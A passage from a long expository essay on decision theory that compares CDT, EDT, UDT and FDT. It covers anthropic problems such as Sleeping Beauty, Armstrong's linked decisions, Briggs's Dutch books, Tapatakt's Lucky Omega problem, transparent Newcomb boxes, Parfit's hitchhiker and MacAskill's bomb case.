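The $910 figure also depends on the assumption that the other deciders will do whatever she does. A follower of CDT treats their answers as fixed. Suppose she gives probability p to the others all saying yea, if there are any others, and 1 − p to their all saying nay. Yea is worth $10 + p × $900, and nay is worth $700 − p × $630, so she says yea if p is above about 0.45. If she expects the others to say nay, she also says nay, which is the better policy. But if she expects them to say yea, she does too, and a group of such people can settle on the worse policy. Both policies are ratifiable, as in the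 case where Omega runs two simulations and wants both to pay.

A follower of EDT who is confident that people like her will answer as she does has no such choice. She expects $910 from yea and $700 from nay, so she says yea.

### Dividing the responsibility

Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies in green rooms should divide the responsibility for what they do together. In the paperclip version, a copy is 1/18 responsible for the paperclip created after heads and ½ responsible for the three destroyed after tails. Accepting is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips, so the copy refuses.

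This always restores the prior rule's answer when the deciders in each branch choose alike, and a short calculation shows why. Let n(s) be the number of deciders in branch s, let n̄ be the average number by the prior, and let U(s) be the total result of the shared choice. A decider's posterior for s is P(s) × n(s) / n̄. If she claims only her share of the result, U(s) / n(s), the number of deciders cancels:

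Σₛ [P(s) × n(s) / n̄] × [U(s) / n(s)] = (1/n̄) × Σₛ P(s) × U(s)

The result is the prior value divided by a constant, n̄. In the charity problem, n̄ is 5, so a decider values yea at $110 and nay at $140. In the green rooms problem, n̄ is 10, and accepting is worth −$2 to each decider.

The sum works, but it is less clear why anyone should accept it. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww". A commenter offered a justification that changes the rules so that the organiser gives each decider an equal share of the money, which she then donates herself. Her own donation is then $1,000/9 in the nine-decider case, and she should compare $110 with $140.

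Under the original rules, if one of the nine deciders votes differently from the others after tails, the charity loses the whole $1,000. In a causal sense, each decider therefore makes the difference to the full amount, and giving her a ninth of the credit misdescribes the effect of her vote. But if all nine claim the full $1,000, they claim $9,000 in total for a $1,000 donation. Someone who wants to keep the posterior and treat the choice as shared has to correct for this overcounting somewhere.

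### Armstrong's theory of linked decisions

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that there is no settled probability of being a particular copy. If Sleeping Beauty wants her credence to match how often she is right, the right credence depends on whether she counts wakings or whole experiments. Her behaviour doesn't settle the right credence either, because a follower of CDT with one belief rule generally acts like a follower of EDT with the other. Anthropic decision theory therefore uses only the prior and the agent's values to find the linked decision that is best for all the copies who will make it.

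Armstrong's main example is a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Someone offers it to Beauty each time she wakes, once after heads and twice after tails, and the problem is how much she should pay for it. The selfish cases are easier to imagine if the coin instead determines whether one or two people are created, with each of the two equally likely to be the one created after heads.

| What Beauty wants | Value of buying at price x, by the prior | Highest price worth paying |
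|---|---|---|
| To further a single cause, or the total welfare of her copies | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x | £2/3 |
| To raise the average welfare of her copies | ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x | £1/2 |
| Her own welfare, if she is one particular body | ½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x | £2/3 |
| Her own welfare, if she is whoever has her mind | ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x | £1/2 |

The third row has ¼ because a person who identifies with her body loses nothing in a heads world where only the other body exists. In the fourth row, she identifies with whoever exists after heads. People expect a thirder to pay £2/3 and a halver to pay £1/2, but here the difference comes entirely from what Beauty cares about.

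Oddly, if she averages over Ω other people as well as her copies, her highest price rises with the number of other people. It becomes (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) pounds, which is 57 pence with one other person, 65 pence with ten, and close to £2/3 with a large population. Armstrong compares this to the way a halver's credence shifts when onlookers are included in the count. The effect seems less mysterious as a result of averaging than as a result of evidence.

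The green-room problem has 20 copies whichever way the coin lands, so an agent that cares about their total welfare and one that cares about their average welfare both refuse the deal. Its expected value is −$20 for the first agent and −$1 for the second. A copy in a green room that cares only about itself accepts whatever the odds, because it gets $1 if the deal goes through after either result. Before the experiment, the same policy would have been worth −$1 to it, given an equal chance of being any of the 20 copies. The two evaluations conflict because the agent changes whose money it cares about, and no rule for self-locating belief would remove that conflict.

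Armstrong derives these prices from three principles. The first is that an agent can commit its later selves to an act if they remember the commitment and share its preferences. This covers an altruistic Beauty who makes her plan on Sunday. People created as a result of the coin toss did not exist on Sunday and could not plan then, so the second principle is that agents facing the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should choose alike, however their situation arose. In support, Armstrong imagines giving Beauty a drug that erases her memories from before the experiment. It seems that she would not pay to get them back to decide about the coupon. The third principle, which is needed only for the selfish cases, is that agents should choose alike in two problems that have the same possible linked decisions and the same payoffs to each agent from those decisions.

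A critic of paying in Nesov's case can accept the first principle but reject the second. The second takes a verdict about agents who could have made a plan and applies it to agents who never could, and the critic refuses to take that step after a lost toss. Armstrong (2011) presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains and does not claim that it is ideal.

For agents who are not copies, such as the ten people with a charity, Armstrong uses *self-confirming linkings*. A linking is a restriction on which combinations of decisions can occur, and it is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. If two players of a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will choose alike, both will cooperate, which makes the belief true. If both believe that they will choose differently, each will see that defecting is best and defect, which makes the belief false. An agent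 that follows Armstrong's theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone else who would adopt it, then maximises expected utility using its prior probabilities.

Two Beauties can rely on choosing alike at some prices even if they value the coupon slightly differently. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which would make it worth 5 pence more to her. They can still rely on choosing alike if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it, but not if it is in between.

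The ten people can therefore believe that all deciders will answer alike, use the prior to work out that nay is worth $700 and yea $550, and all say nay. But the linking alone doesn't determine their answer. If they held the same belief and used their posterior, they would all say yea, and the belief would still come true. Armstrong also allows that CDT has a self-confirming linking, the belief that everyone decides independently. The choice of nay depends on the rule that one should use the prior, which is the rule in dispute.

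### Which beliefs go with which theory

An agent that wants probabilities can match them to its decision theory. In 2010, the philosopher R. A. Briggs argued for pairing CDT with thirding and EDT with halving, using a Dutch book against each mismatched pair. One of these Dutch books comes from an earlier paper by Christopher Hitchcock.

In Briggs's example, Beauty is offered one bet on Sunday and a second each time she wakes. Rounded to whole dollars, the Sunday bet pays her $17 after heads and costs her $14 after tails. Its expected value is $1.50, so she takes it. The waking bet costs her $19 after heads and pays $6 after tails. If she accepts it whenever she wakes, she loses $2 in total after either heads (17 − 19) or tails (−14 + 6 + 6). In Hitchcock's example, the Sunday bet costs $13 after heads and pays $16 after tails, and the waking bet pays $11 after heads and costs $9 after tails.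 If she accepts every bet, she again loses $2 either way.

| Beauty's theory and rule | Value she gives Briggs's waking bet | Value she gives Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | −$2.33 | −$2.33 |
| CDT with halving | −$6.50 | +$1.00 |
| EDT with thirding | +$1.67 | −$8.33 |
| EDT with halving | −$3.50 | −$3.50 |

A policy of accepting has an expected value of −$3.50 under the prior in both examples. CDT with thirding and EDT with halving recommend refusing both waking bets, while each of the other pairings recommends accepting one.

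Let N(s) be the number of times Beauty wakes in branch s, and let X(s) be what one bet pays there. An agent that follows the prior rule accepts when Σₛ P(s) × N(s) × X(s) is positive. The two good pairings each include N(s) once. CDT with thirding includes it in the credences, and EDT with halving includes it in the payoffs. EDT with thirding includes it twice, and CDT with halving omits it.

Briggs proved that the two good pairings are safe from Dutch books, assuming that Beauty is certain to bet the same way at wakings she can't tell apart, and that accepting a bet gives no evidence about the coin and has no effects beyond the stated payoff. Schwarz makes a similar point about a later variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem. He thinks the right way to revise beliefs there may depend on whether one assesses it by EDT or CDT.

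Briggs also considered accuracy, and again found that the choice between thirding and halving depends on decision theory. Thirding minimizes Beauty's expected inaccuracy if she adds up her errors over all her wakings, which Briggs thinks followers of CDT should do. Halving minimizes it if she averages her errors within each branch, which Briggs recommends for followers of EDT.

Pairing EDT with halving doesn't work in every case. In the green rooms, an agent who uses this pairing refuses the deal if she counts only copies that see green. But Psy-Kosh's deciders know their own names, so a halver who has just become a decider is also 90% confident in tails. If she follows EDT and expects the others to answer as she does, she says yea. Halving doesn't make her say nay, and only the prior rule or something like divided responsibility would.

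### Updating and accepting the result

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) rejects the assumption, made in most of this discussion, that disagreement with the prior is a sign of error. It defends combining EDT with thirding, or with the form of halving that counts all observers, even though the resulting agent falls for Briggs's Dutch book.

He replies that Beauty's choice depends on whether she can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she has nothing to update on yet, and she commits to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is twice as likely as heads, and given that belief, the second bet is a good one. The two bets together lose money, but he doesn't think this makes taking the second a mistake. He compares this to the view that an agent should commit to paying Omega if it gets the chance, but should refuse to pay if it is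 born into the problem.

Someone might ask what use a belief is if Beauty would commit herself not to act on it. DiGiovanni answers that an agent that keeps a commitment isn't ignoring its beliefs, because EDT ranks only the acts available at the time of choice and the commitment has removed some of them. He finds no appeal in the principle that choices should be best by the prior once he is no longer in that earlier position, but he grants that he can't show its defenders to be wrong.

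DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs to suit a decision theory. Someone unsure whether to accept CDT or EDT would have to adjust her credence in tails to reflect how much she trusts each theory. In Armstrong's cases, her credence would also have to depend on how much she cares about her copies. DiGiovanni can think of no other subject in which beliefs about the world should depend on one's values in this way. This is a strong objection to Briggs's pairings if they are meant as an account of what is likely to be true. It has less force against Armstrong, who doesn't treat the prices as beliefs, and none against an agent that uses its posterior to describe the world and its prior to make choices.

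Halving does not guarantee agreement with the prior either, even under EDT. According to DiGiovanni, the proof of agreement requires that the agents who share my evidence are exactly those who choose as I do, and that I care about their payoffs as much as my own. In 2017, Vincent Conitzer found a case where agents with slightly different evidence plausibly choose alike, and EDT with halving accepts a sure loss. Psy-Kosh's deciders are in a similar position.

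In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a critic compared combining EDT with thirding to following two recipes for purple paint at once. One recipe adds red first and the other adds it second. Either works alone, but a painter who follows both adds red twice, and the second addition corresponds to the extra factor N(s) in EDT with thirding. DiGiovanni replied that thirding is a claim about what to believe and EDT is a claim about what to do, so they aren't two recipes for the same result. He added that he was never aiming for agreement with the prior.

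The Dutch book is harder to dismiss than a lost toss in the mugging, where Nesov's agent can say that refusing would have cost it money only in a branch that did not happen. But Beauty ends $2 poorer than if she had never bet, whichever way the coin landed. Foreseeing the second bet doesn't help her on Sunday either, because the first adds $1.50 to her expected total whatever she does later. DiGiovanni therefore has to argue that the Beauty who wakes can't be blamed for a loss that depends partly on an earlier choice. He cites Brian Hedden, who holds that we should judge the stages of one person's life like separate people, who can do badly together without any of them choosing wrongly.

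Another commenter pointed out that an agent able to rewrite itself would usually make itself stop updating, so in time nearly all agents would descend from ones that had. The commenter thought it would be strange if updating were correct but almost no agent did it. DiGiovanni answered that those agents' predecessors had bound them not to update, whereas he has no such predecessor. The commenter then asked why, if he resolved today to follow his present prior in future, he shouldn't also honour the resolution he would have made at fifteen had he known about these problems. DiGiovanni replied that doing so would correct a mistake only from his earlier self's point of view, which he no longer holds.

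## When a randomly drawn program turns out to be the agent's own

So far, Omega has simulated agents only to predict what they would do. In *Lucky Omega Problem*, a post by the LessWrong user Tapatakt, Omega instead draws a program at random, and it happens to be the agent's own. The post reworks Tapatakt's *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* of April 2025, which has a similar structure but uses Newcomb's boxes.

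In the story, a Programmer has answered about three million of Omega's problems, sending a new program each time. Tired of this, the Programmer writes one general-purpose program, the Agent, which maximises the Programmer's utility in whatever problem the Programmer pastes into its code. In the newest problem, Omega draws a program X at random from all programs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ commands in a certain language. The submitted program plays a prisoner's dilemma against X, and the Programmer receives the payoff. Before it moves, the submitted program is told truthfully whether X has the same source code. Omega always tells X "yes", even when the code differs.

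| Programmer's payoff | X cooperates | X does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Submitted program does not cooperate | 3 | 1 |

X's cooperation always adds 2 units, and the submitted program's cooperation always subtracts 1. X gains nothing itself. The Programmer submits the Agent, and the Agent is told "yes". Should the Agent cooperate?

Tapatakt adds some details to rule out distracting doubts, such as the Agent's worry that it is running inside a larger program that will reverse its answer. Omega's draw strongly favours simple programs, the Programmer has made the Agent's code very short, and the language has a function that returns a program's own source code. The Agent also cares about the Programmer's payoff only if the Agent is in the problem described in its code, so it can safely assume that it is.

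### Four verdicts

An Agent that follows CDT cooperates when it is unsure whether it is X or the submitted program. If it is X, cooperating gains the Programmer 2 units, and if it is the submitted program, cooperating loses the Programmer 1. If its credence in being X is q, the expected gain from cooperating is 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, which is positive when q is above ⅓. Tapatakt puts q close to 1, since X always gets the answer "yes" and a submitted program almost never does. That is too high if the Agent is certain that the Programmer submitted its code. Such an Agent learns from "yes" that its code is running twice, so q is ½ and the expected gain is half a unit, which is still enough for it to cooperate. It doesn't need a special reason to care about the other copy's winnings, because both copies want the Programmer to do well.

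FDT gives the same verdict. The Agent's decision procedure determines what X does, and perhaps also what the submitted program does. The Agent wants X to cooperate and the submitted program not to, but X's cooperation matters twice as much.

Tapatakt also describes a "logical approach", which may correspond to another theory in the same family. Many of the programs Omega could have drawn use the Agent's decision procedure but not its exact code. The Programmer's expected utility under the prior is higher if all of these programs cooperate on "yes", so the Agent should cooperate.

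Only UDT gives a different answer, on Tapatakt's reading that it requires acting as the best program in the Agent's place would. The best program to submit, D, never cooperates. The program to compare it with is Y, which cooperates on "yes" but not on "no".

| Program that Omega draws as X | Payoff from submitting Y | Payoff from submitting D |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| Any other program that cooperates on "yes" | 3 | 3 |
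| Any other program that does not | 1 | 1 |

D never does worse than Y, and it does better when Omega draws Y. In that case Y receives "yes" and cooperates with its copy, while D receives "no" and exploits it. Y gets 2 units against its own copy and D gets 1 against its own, but these results come from different draws, and submitting Y doesn't make Omega more likely to draw it.

The case for D is equally strong in the earlier version. There, Omega draws a program, runs it, and puts $1,000,000 in the first box if the drawn program takes one box. The submitted program is told whether the drawn program matches it. A program that takes one box only when there is a match does as well as one that always takes both, except when Omega draws that same program. It then gets $1,000,000, whereas the program that always takes both would have got $1,001,000 with the same draw.

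For the Programmer, D's advantage is only m units, where m is the tiny probability of drawing Y. But an Agent that has heard "yes" knows that the unlikely match has occurred, so a whole unit is at stake for the Agent. One reader of the earlier version regretted spending an hour on the puzzle because it seemed to concern an unimaginably small amount of money, a complaint that is fair only from the Programmer's position.

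### Choosing a program and choosing an output

All three approaches that recommend cooperating agree that the Programmer should have submitted D. These recommendations are consistent because the Programmer and the Agent are choosing different things, even when Omega has drawn the Agent's code as X.

| Programmer's payoff when X is the Agent | The Agent's code cooperates on "yes" | The Agent's code does not |
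|---|---|---|
| Programmer submitted the Agent | 2 | 1 |
| Programmer submitted D | 3 | 1 |

The Programmer chooses a row. The bottom row is better if the Agent's code cooperates on "yes", and the rows are equal if it doesn't. The Agent can't choose a row, because the Programmer has already made that choice. If the Agent chooses anything, it chooses a column, and the left column is better in both rows. Ideally for the Programmer, programs like the Agent would cooperate and someone would submit D against them.

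An Agent that tries to do what D would have done therefore doesn't get D's 3 units. It doesn't cooperate, and neither does X, because X has the same code and input, so the Programmer gets 1. Rewriting itself on hearing "yes" would not help, since X would rewrite itself in the same way.

The advice to do what the best program would do therefore combines an evaluation of programs, in which X stays the same whatever the Programmer submits, with a choice by the Agent, in which X may change. In Newcomb's problem, the best program to submit is also the one whose output is best, because a programmer who submits a one-boxing program to a predictor that studies it changes the prediction as well as the act.

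It isn't obvious that UDT has to be read Tapatakt's way. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent asks what would follow if its procedure returned a certain output wherever a program calls it. One of the possible draws in Lucky Omega is a run of the Agent's own procedure. If the Agent counts that run, it should cooperate even though it uses the prior. This also explains why the case only seems to contradict Taylor's theorem that CDT with thirding can follow any policy UDT recommends, since the theorem lets the behaviour of a copy change with the policy. (Tapatakt suspected that the problem fails to meet one of the theorem's assumptions.)

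A commenter on the earlier version appealed to the revised form of UDT, which scores complete mappings from inputs to outputs. Tapatakt replied that the advice to follow the best program already meant this. But scoring complete mappings doesn't determine whether X's behaviour changes with the mapping being scored. If X's behaviour does change, the best mapping is to cooperate on "yes" and not on "no". If it is fixed, the best mapping is never to cooperate.

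### Whether the dispute is about which distribution to use

The main reply in the comments on *Lucky Omega Problem* traces the disagreement to updating. The Programmer would want to submit a program that cooperates on "yes" if Omega always drew the submitted program, but not if Omega draws at random. The commenter thinks the only remaining question is whether the Agent should maximise by the updated distribution, in which the programs match, or by the original one. In the commenter's view, no deeper fact will settle this, because maximising by different distributions naturally leads to different acts, and we can only ask which distribution better fits what we want to call maximisation.

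The commenter finds it more intuitive to update. The Programmer, who had not updated, could have made the Agent into "a dumb Defect-rock" but chose not to. However, the commenter considers this a subjective judgement that decision theorists may never agree on.

Another commenter thinks the UDT answer is right and doesn't see what is weird about it. The comment gives no argument, but an obvious one would compare Y with D. Anyone who ranks programs by how well they do over all of Omega's draws will put D first.

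The reply about distributions leaves out that cooperation becomes better when X's act varies with the submitted program's act, not when the Programmer learns which program Omega drew. When the commenter supposes that Omega always draws the submitted program, X changes whenever the Programmer submits something else. If the Programmer instead learns, before submitting anything, that Omega has drawn Y, the Programmer has updated on the draw but should still submit D, for 3 units instead of 2.

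The expected values under the prior show the same thing. Let m be the probability that Omega draws the Agent's exact code, and M the probability that it draws any program with the Agent's decision procedure, including the Agent itself. The Agent does not cooperate on "no".

| What changes if the answer to "yes" is to cooperate | Gain in the Programmer's expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Only what the submitted program does | −m |
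| What the Agent's code does wherever it runs | +m |
| What every program with the Agent's procedure does | 2M − m |

None of these figures is conditioned on the programs matching. If we condition on Omega having drawn the Agent, −m becomes −1 and +m becomes +1, so neither verdict is reversed. One can therefore refuse to update and still think the Agent should cooperate, as in the logical approach. To get the opposite answer from the prior, one must also hold fixed what X does.

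### Programs that do the opposite

The same commenter had made another argument for refusing, under *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, that doesn't depend on holding the Agent's output fixed. In that problem, Omega draws every program with equal probability, and every program has an "evil twin" that makes the opposite choice. If the Agent's procedure takes one box when the programs match, the twin takes two. Omega is as likely to draw the twin as the Agent, so the Agent's choice doesn't affect the overall chance that the first box is full.

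Another reader worked this out for a world with only two programs, b and its twin c, which take opposite decisions when told that the drawn program is their own. Both take two boxes when it isn't. Suppose the Programmer submits b. If b takes one box on a match, its expected payoff is

½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500

When Omega draws c, which takes two boxes on a match, the first box is empty and b gets only $1,000. If b takes both boxes on a match, it gets $1,000 when Omega draws b. But c then takes one box, so b gets $1,001,000 when Omega draws c, and its expected payoff is

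½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,001,000 = $501,000

Taking both boxes is $500 better. The first box is full for one of the two draws whatever b does, so b's choice affects only whether it takes the $1,000.

One could try to avoid this by writing a program that treats its twin differently from other opponents. The commenter replies that the new program also has a twin, and so does any program written to replace it. No program can be designed to gain when Omega draws it without also giving something up when Omega draws its opposite.

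This argument depends on the twin being about as likely as the Agent. In Lucky Omega it probably isn't, because Omega is much more likely to draw simple programs, and a program that runs the Agent's code and then reverses the answer has to be longer. Let the twin's probability be t. If the Agent cooperates on "yes", the two draws together contribute 2m + t to the Programmer's expected utility. If it doesn't, they contribute m + 3t, because the twin then cooperates with an Agent that exploits it. Cooperating is better when m is more than twice t. So the details Tapatakt added to keep the Agent from worrying about running inside another program also weaken one of the better arguments for refusing.

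The reader who worked out the two-program case also objected more broadly that the argument for one-boxing illegitimately assumes that b can increase the number of one-boxers among all programs. The number of programs that take one box on a given input is a fixed fact about the language. But a program's output when a predictor runs it in the ordinary Newcomb's problem is just as fixed, and FDT treats that output as open. If the objection is sound, it also threatens FDT's reason for taking one box in that problem, unless a deliberate simulation differs in some relevant way from a random draw that happens to pick the agent's program.

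### A prediction that nobody made

Tapatakt suggests that a prediction may matter to an agent's choice only if the two have a common cause. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's character or code before the prediction leads to both the prediction and the act. In Lucky Omega, nothing about the submitted program influenced the draw. The Agent and X are connected only because they are the same program, so on this principle the Agent should ignore the connection and refuse.

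Under the principle, the Programmer and the Agent agree on what the Agent should do, but the right act depends on how a copy came to exist. Suppose Omega had read the Agent's code and deliberately used it as X. After "yes", the Agent would face the same opponent, with the same code, input and payoffs, as in the lucky case. Yet under the principle it should cooperate if Omega copied it and refuse if Omega drew it by chance. An Agent that refuses after the lucky draw knows that X is refusing too, and that the Programmer is getting 1 unit instead of 2. A critic can fairly ask why the copy's history should matter to an Agent that already knows exactly what the copy is.

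Alternatively, we could say that predictions can be relevant even when they come true by accident. The Agent then cooperates, and we have to accept that a simple program like D has a higher expected utility than an ideally rational agent, even though nobody set out to predict that agent. Tapatakt finds this result weird too.

This is less surprising when compared with a problem in which Omega does single out a theory, which *Identity and quining in UDT* calls the "UDT anti-Newcomb problem". Omega fills the boxes as usual, but instead of simulating the player, it simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place. A UDT agent sees no difference from Newcomb's problem, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. The post concludes that something is wrong with UDT as usually defined, because a UDT agent facing this problem would rewrite itself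 if it could.

Lucky Omega's draw favours short programs regardless of how they make decisions, so a defender of UDT can't object that it is rigged against one theory, as they could with the anti-Newcomb problem. But the two problems reward an outsider for the same reason. The CDT player gets the million only because UDT agents take one box, just as D gets 3 units only when the program it meets cooperates. If UDT agents took both boxes, the first box would be empty and the CDT player would get $1,000. So a program's higher score doesn't show that the agent it exploits would do better by copying it.

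The Agent never held the Programmer's prior, which makes it harder to argue that the Agent should use it. When the Agent starts running, the draw is over and its input is already "yes". Like an agent born into the mugging, it was never uncertain about the result, although it can work out from the problem statement how unlikely a match was. The main commenter finds it unnatural for the Agent to reconstruct that prior and act on it, but sees some case for doing so. The commenter's reasons are that the Programmer built the Agent for a purpose, would have hard-coded refusal if more careful, and might want the Agent to correct the oversight.

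But refusing may not correct it. Before submitting, the Programmer would have wanted to send D. Once the Agent is in the game and Omega has drawn its code, the Programmer can no longer send D and should hope that the Agent cooperates, since that brings 2 units instead of 1. The same is true for a Programmer who has submitted the Agent but not yet heard about the draw, because a match is the only case in which the Agent's answer to "yes" affects the payoff in a game it plays. The Programmer's mistake was to submit the Agent, and the Agent can't undo that by refusing.

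When asked whether they would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, this commenter said it depends on the coin. If the result were a mathematical fact that is hard enough to work out, the commenter would probably pay, because they identify strongly with their self of a moment earlier, who did not yet know it. The Agent in Lucky Omega has no such earlier self, so someone with this view can pay the mugger and still think the Agent should update and cooperate.

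## When the agent can see what was predicted: transparent boxes, the hitchhiker and the bomb

In Lucky Omega, the Agent learns from the word "yes" that its own code has turned up as its opponent. In other problems, the agent can see what a predictor has forecast about it before it chooses. The simplest is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor that has been right 99% of the time predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise box B is empty. The agent sees the million and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

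Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the problem to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose subject opens the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000.

The words "on seeing both boxes full" are needed to make the problem consistent. Without them, an agent could decide to take both boxes if it sees the million and only box B if box B is empty, and any forecast the boxes showed would be false. With them, the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full. The agent has four policies, since it can take one box or both in each of the two cases.

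| Policy | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|
| Take one box if B is full, both if it is empty | $990,010 |
| Take one box either way | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes either way | $11,000 |
| Take both if B is full, one if it is empty | $10,010 |

The first figure is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, and the third is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000. Under the prior rule, the agent should therefore leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. The same policy is best with any predictor who is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

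The chance event here is whether the predictor is right, rather than a coin toss. The agent can work out the result from what it sees and what it is going to do. If box B is full, the predictor was right if the agent is going to take only that box, and wrong if it is going to take both.

Agents that update take both boxes. If they see that box B is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking only B yields $1,000,000, whether we calculate by causal effects or by conditional probability. EDT therefore recommends taking one box when B is closed and two when it is open. A follower of EDT expects $990,000 with the box closed and $11,000 with it open, so it would pay up to $979,000 not to see inside. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT because they think a rational agent should never expect free information to harm it. Followers of UDT and FDT take only box B, so they have no reason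 to pay to avoid seeing inside.

### The driver who can tell whether you will pay

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, where he keeps his money. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so both of them know he won't pay, and he spends the night in the desert.

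Later writers made the stakes higher. In Yudkowsky's version, which Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* reproduces, the traveller is dying of thirst and the driver is a selfish expert at reading faces. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, detects lies with 99% accuracy, and leaves behind anyone she expects not to pay. Dying is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

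A traveller whose policy is to pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. One whose policy is to refuse expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Subtracting each loss from $1,001,000 gives $990,010 and $11,000, the values of the corresponding policies with transparent boxes. Reaching the city corresponds to the full box, and refusing to pay the driver corresponds to taking the extra $1,000.

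Once in the city, an agent that follows CDT keeps the money because nothing it does now can put it back in the desert. An agent that follows EDT also keeps the money, because it is already certain that it is safe and paying would only be evidence that it is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, although the payoffs have the same structure. They suggest that refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life, while nobody feels they owe the predictor anything. That may be right, but it doesn't show which intuition to correct. Someone who pays out of gratitude values something besides money, and gratitude gives a purely selfish traveller no reason to pay.

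Parfit considers whether the man could decide, in the desert, to keep his promise. He answers that nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. It would be better for the man to be trustworthy, and under the theory of self-interest that Parfit is examining, he should become so if he can. Paying would still be irrational under that theory. Parfit sees no contradiction in this, because a disposition can be worth having even if it leads to some irrational acts. Most critics of FDT take a similar position.

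### How FDT sets aside what the agent can see

FDT uses an observation only to pick which output of the procedure to treat as open, so Yudkowsky and Soares keep the response to a full box separate from the response to an empty one. The predictor fills box B with probability 0.99 if the procedure's output for a full box is to take one box, and with probability 0.01 if it is to take both. Let q be the probability that the agent takes both boxes when B is empty. Taking one box when B is full then has an expected value of $990,000 + $10q, and taking both has one of $10,010 + $990q, so taking one is better whatever q is. When the agent considers taking both boxes, it imagines that B is probably empty, even though it sees that B is full.

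This works only if the agent disregards something it knows. In a diagram of the hitchhiker's problem, arrows run from the output of the traveller's procedure to the driver's forecast, and from the forecast to the traveller's arrival in the city. To evaluate an output, the agent fixes it in the diagram and works out what follows. One method keeps everything else the agent has observed, while another discards its observations of anything downstream of the output and recalculates those values.

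With physical causes, the two methods give the same answer, because nobody has yet observed the effects of the act. In the hitchhiker's diagram they give different answers, because the traveller has already observed a downstream fact, that they are in the city. A second choice is whether to cut the arrows that lead into the output, as CDT does with an act, or to leave them in place, as EDT does.

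| | Keep what was observed downstream | Discard it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the incoming arrows | EDT, which refuses to pay | An evidential relative of FDT, which pays |
| Cut the incoming arrows | Refuses to pay | FDT, which pays |

Discarding only the information that depends on the agent's output is less drastic than not updating at all. In counterfactual mugging, the coin doesn't depend on the agent's output, so an agent following this narrower rule still updates on tails and refuses to pay Omega, though it pays the driver in the hitchhiker problem. An FDT agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT, pays in both cases. So an argument for paying the driver is not by itself an argument for paying Omega.

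Either way, someone has to say which facts depend on a procedure's output, which is itself a mathematical fact. Statisticians can infer arrows between ordinary variables from the patterns of independence among them, and a theorist could try the same with mathematical facts. But those patterns are visible only while the facts are uncertain, so the agent would need either a way to return to not knowing them or a measure of how much a proof of one fact helps to prove another.

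### Whether anything depends on the agent's output

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He objects that the theory asks the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If a procedure returns "one box", then "it returns both" is mathematically false. Mathematicians who suppose a falsehood are willing to derive anything that follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the procedure returned "both", the million would be there and also not be there. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that an agent needs to answer only a narrow range of such questions. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that one is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is an ordinary possibility, and he doesn't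 see why Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, considers predictors who have no model of the agent, such as one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Similarly, in the hitchhiker problem, if a driver gives lifts to anyone with a Scottish accent because Scots usually pay, a Scottish follower of FDT accepts the lift and doesn't pay. Demski replied in the comments that taking both boxes may well be right when the prediction is so crude. MacAskill thinks this takes away much of FDT's appeal, because the case for taking one box didn't seem to depend on how the predictor worked.

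MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, and different functions if they use it as we do. Demski answered that he needs such facts anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. This reply will satisfy only those who already think that whether an organism suffers depends on what it computes.

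### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which FDT recommends a fatal act. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death slowly. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise she put nothing in it. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

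Suppose that death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the desert. An agent that always takes Left dies only if the predictor makes a mistake, so its expected loss is

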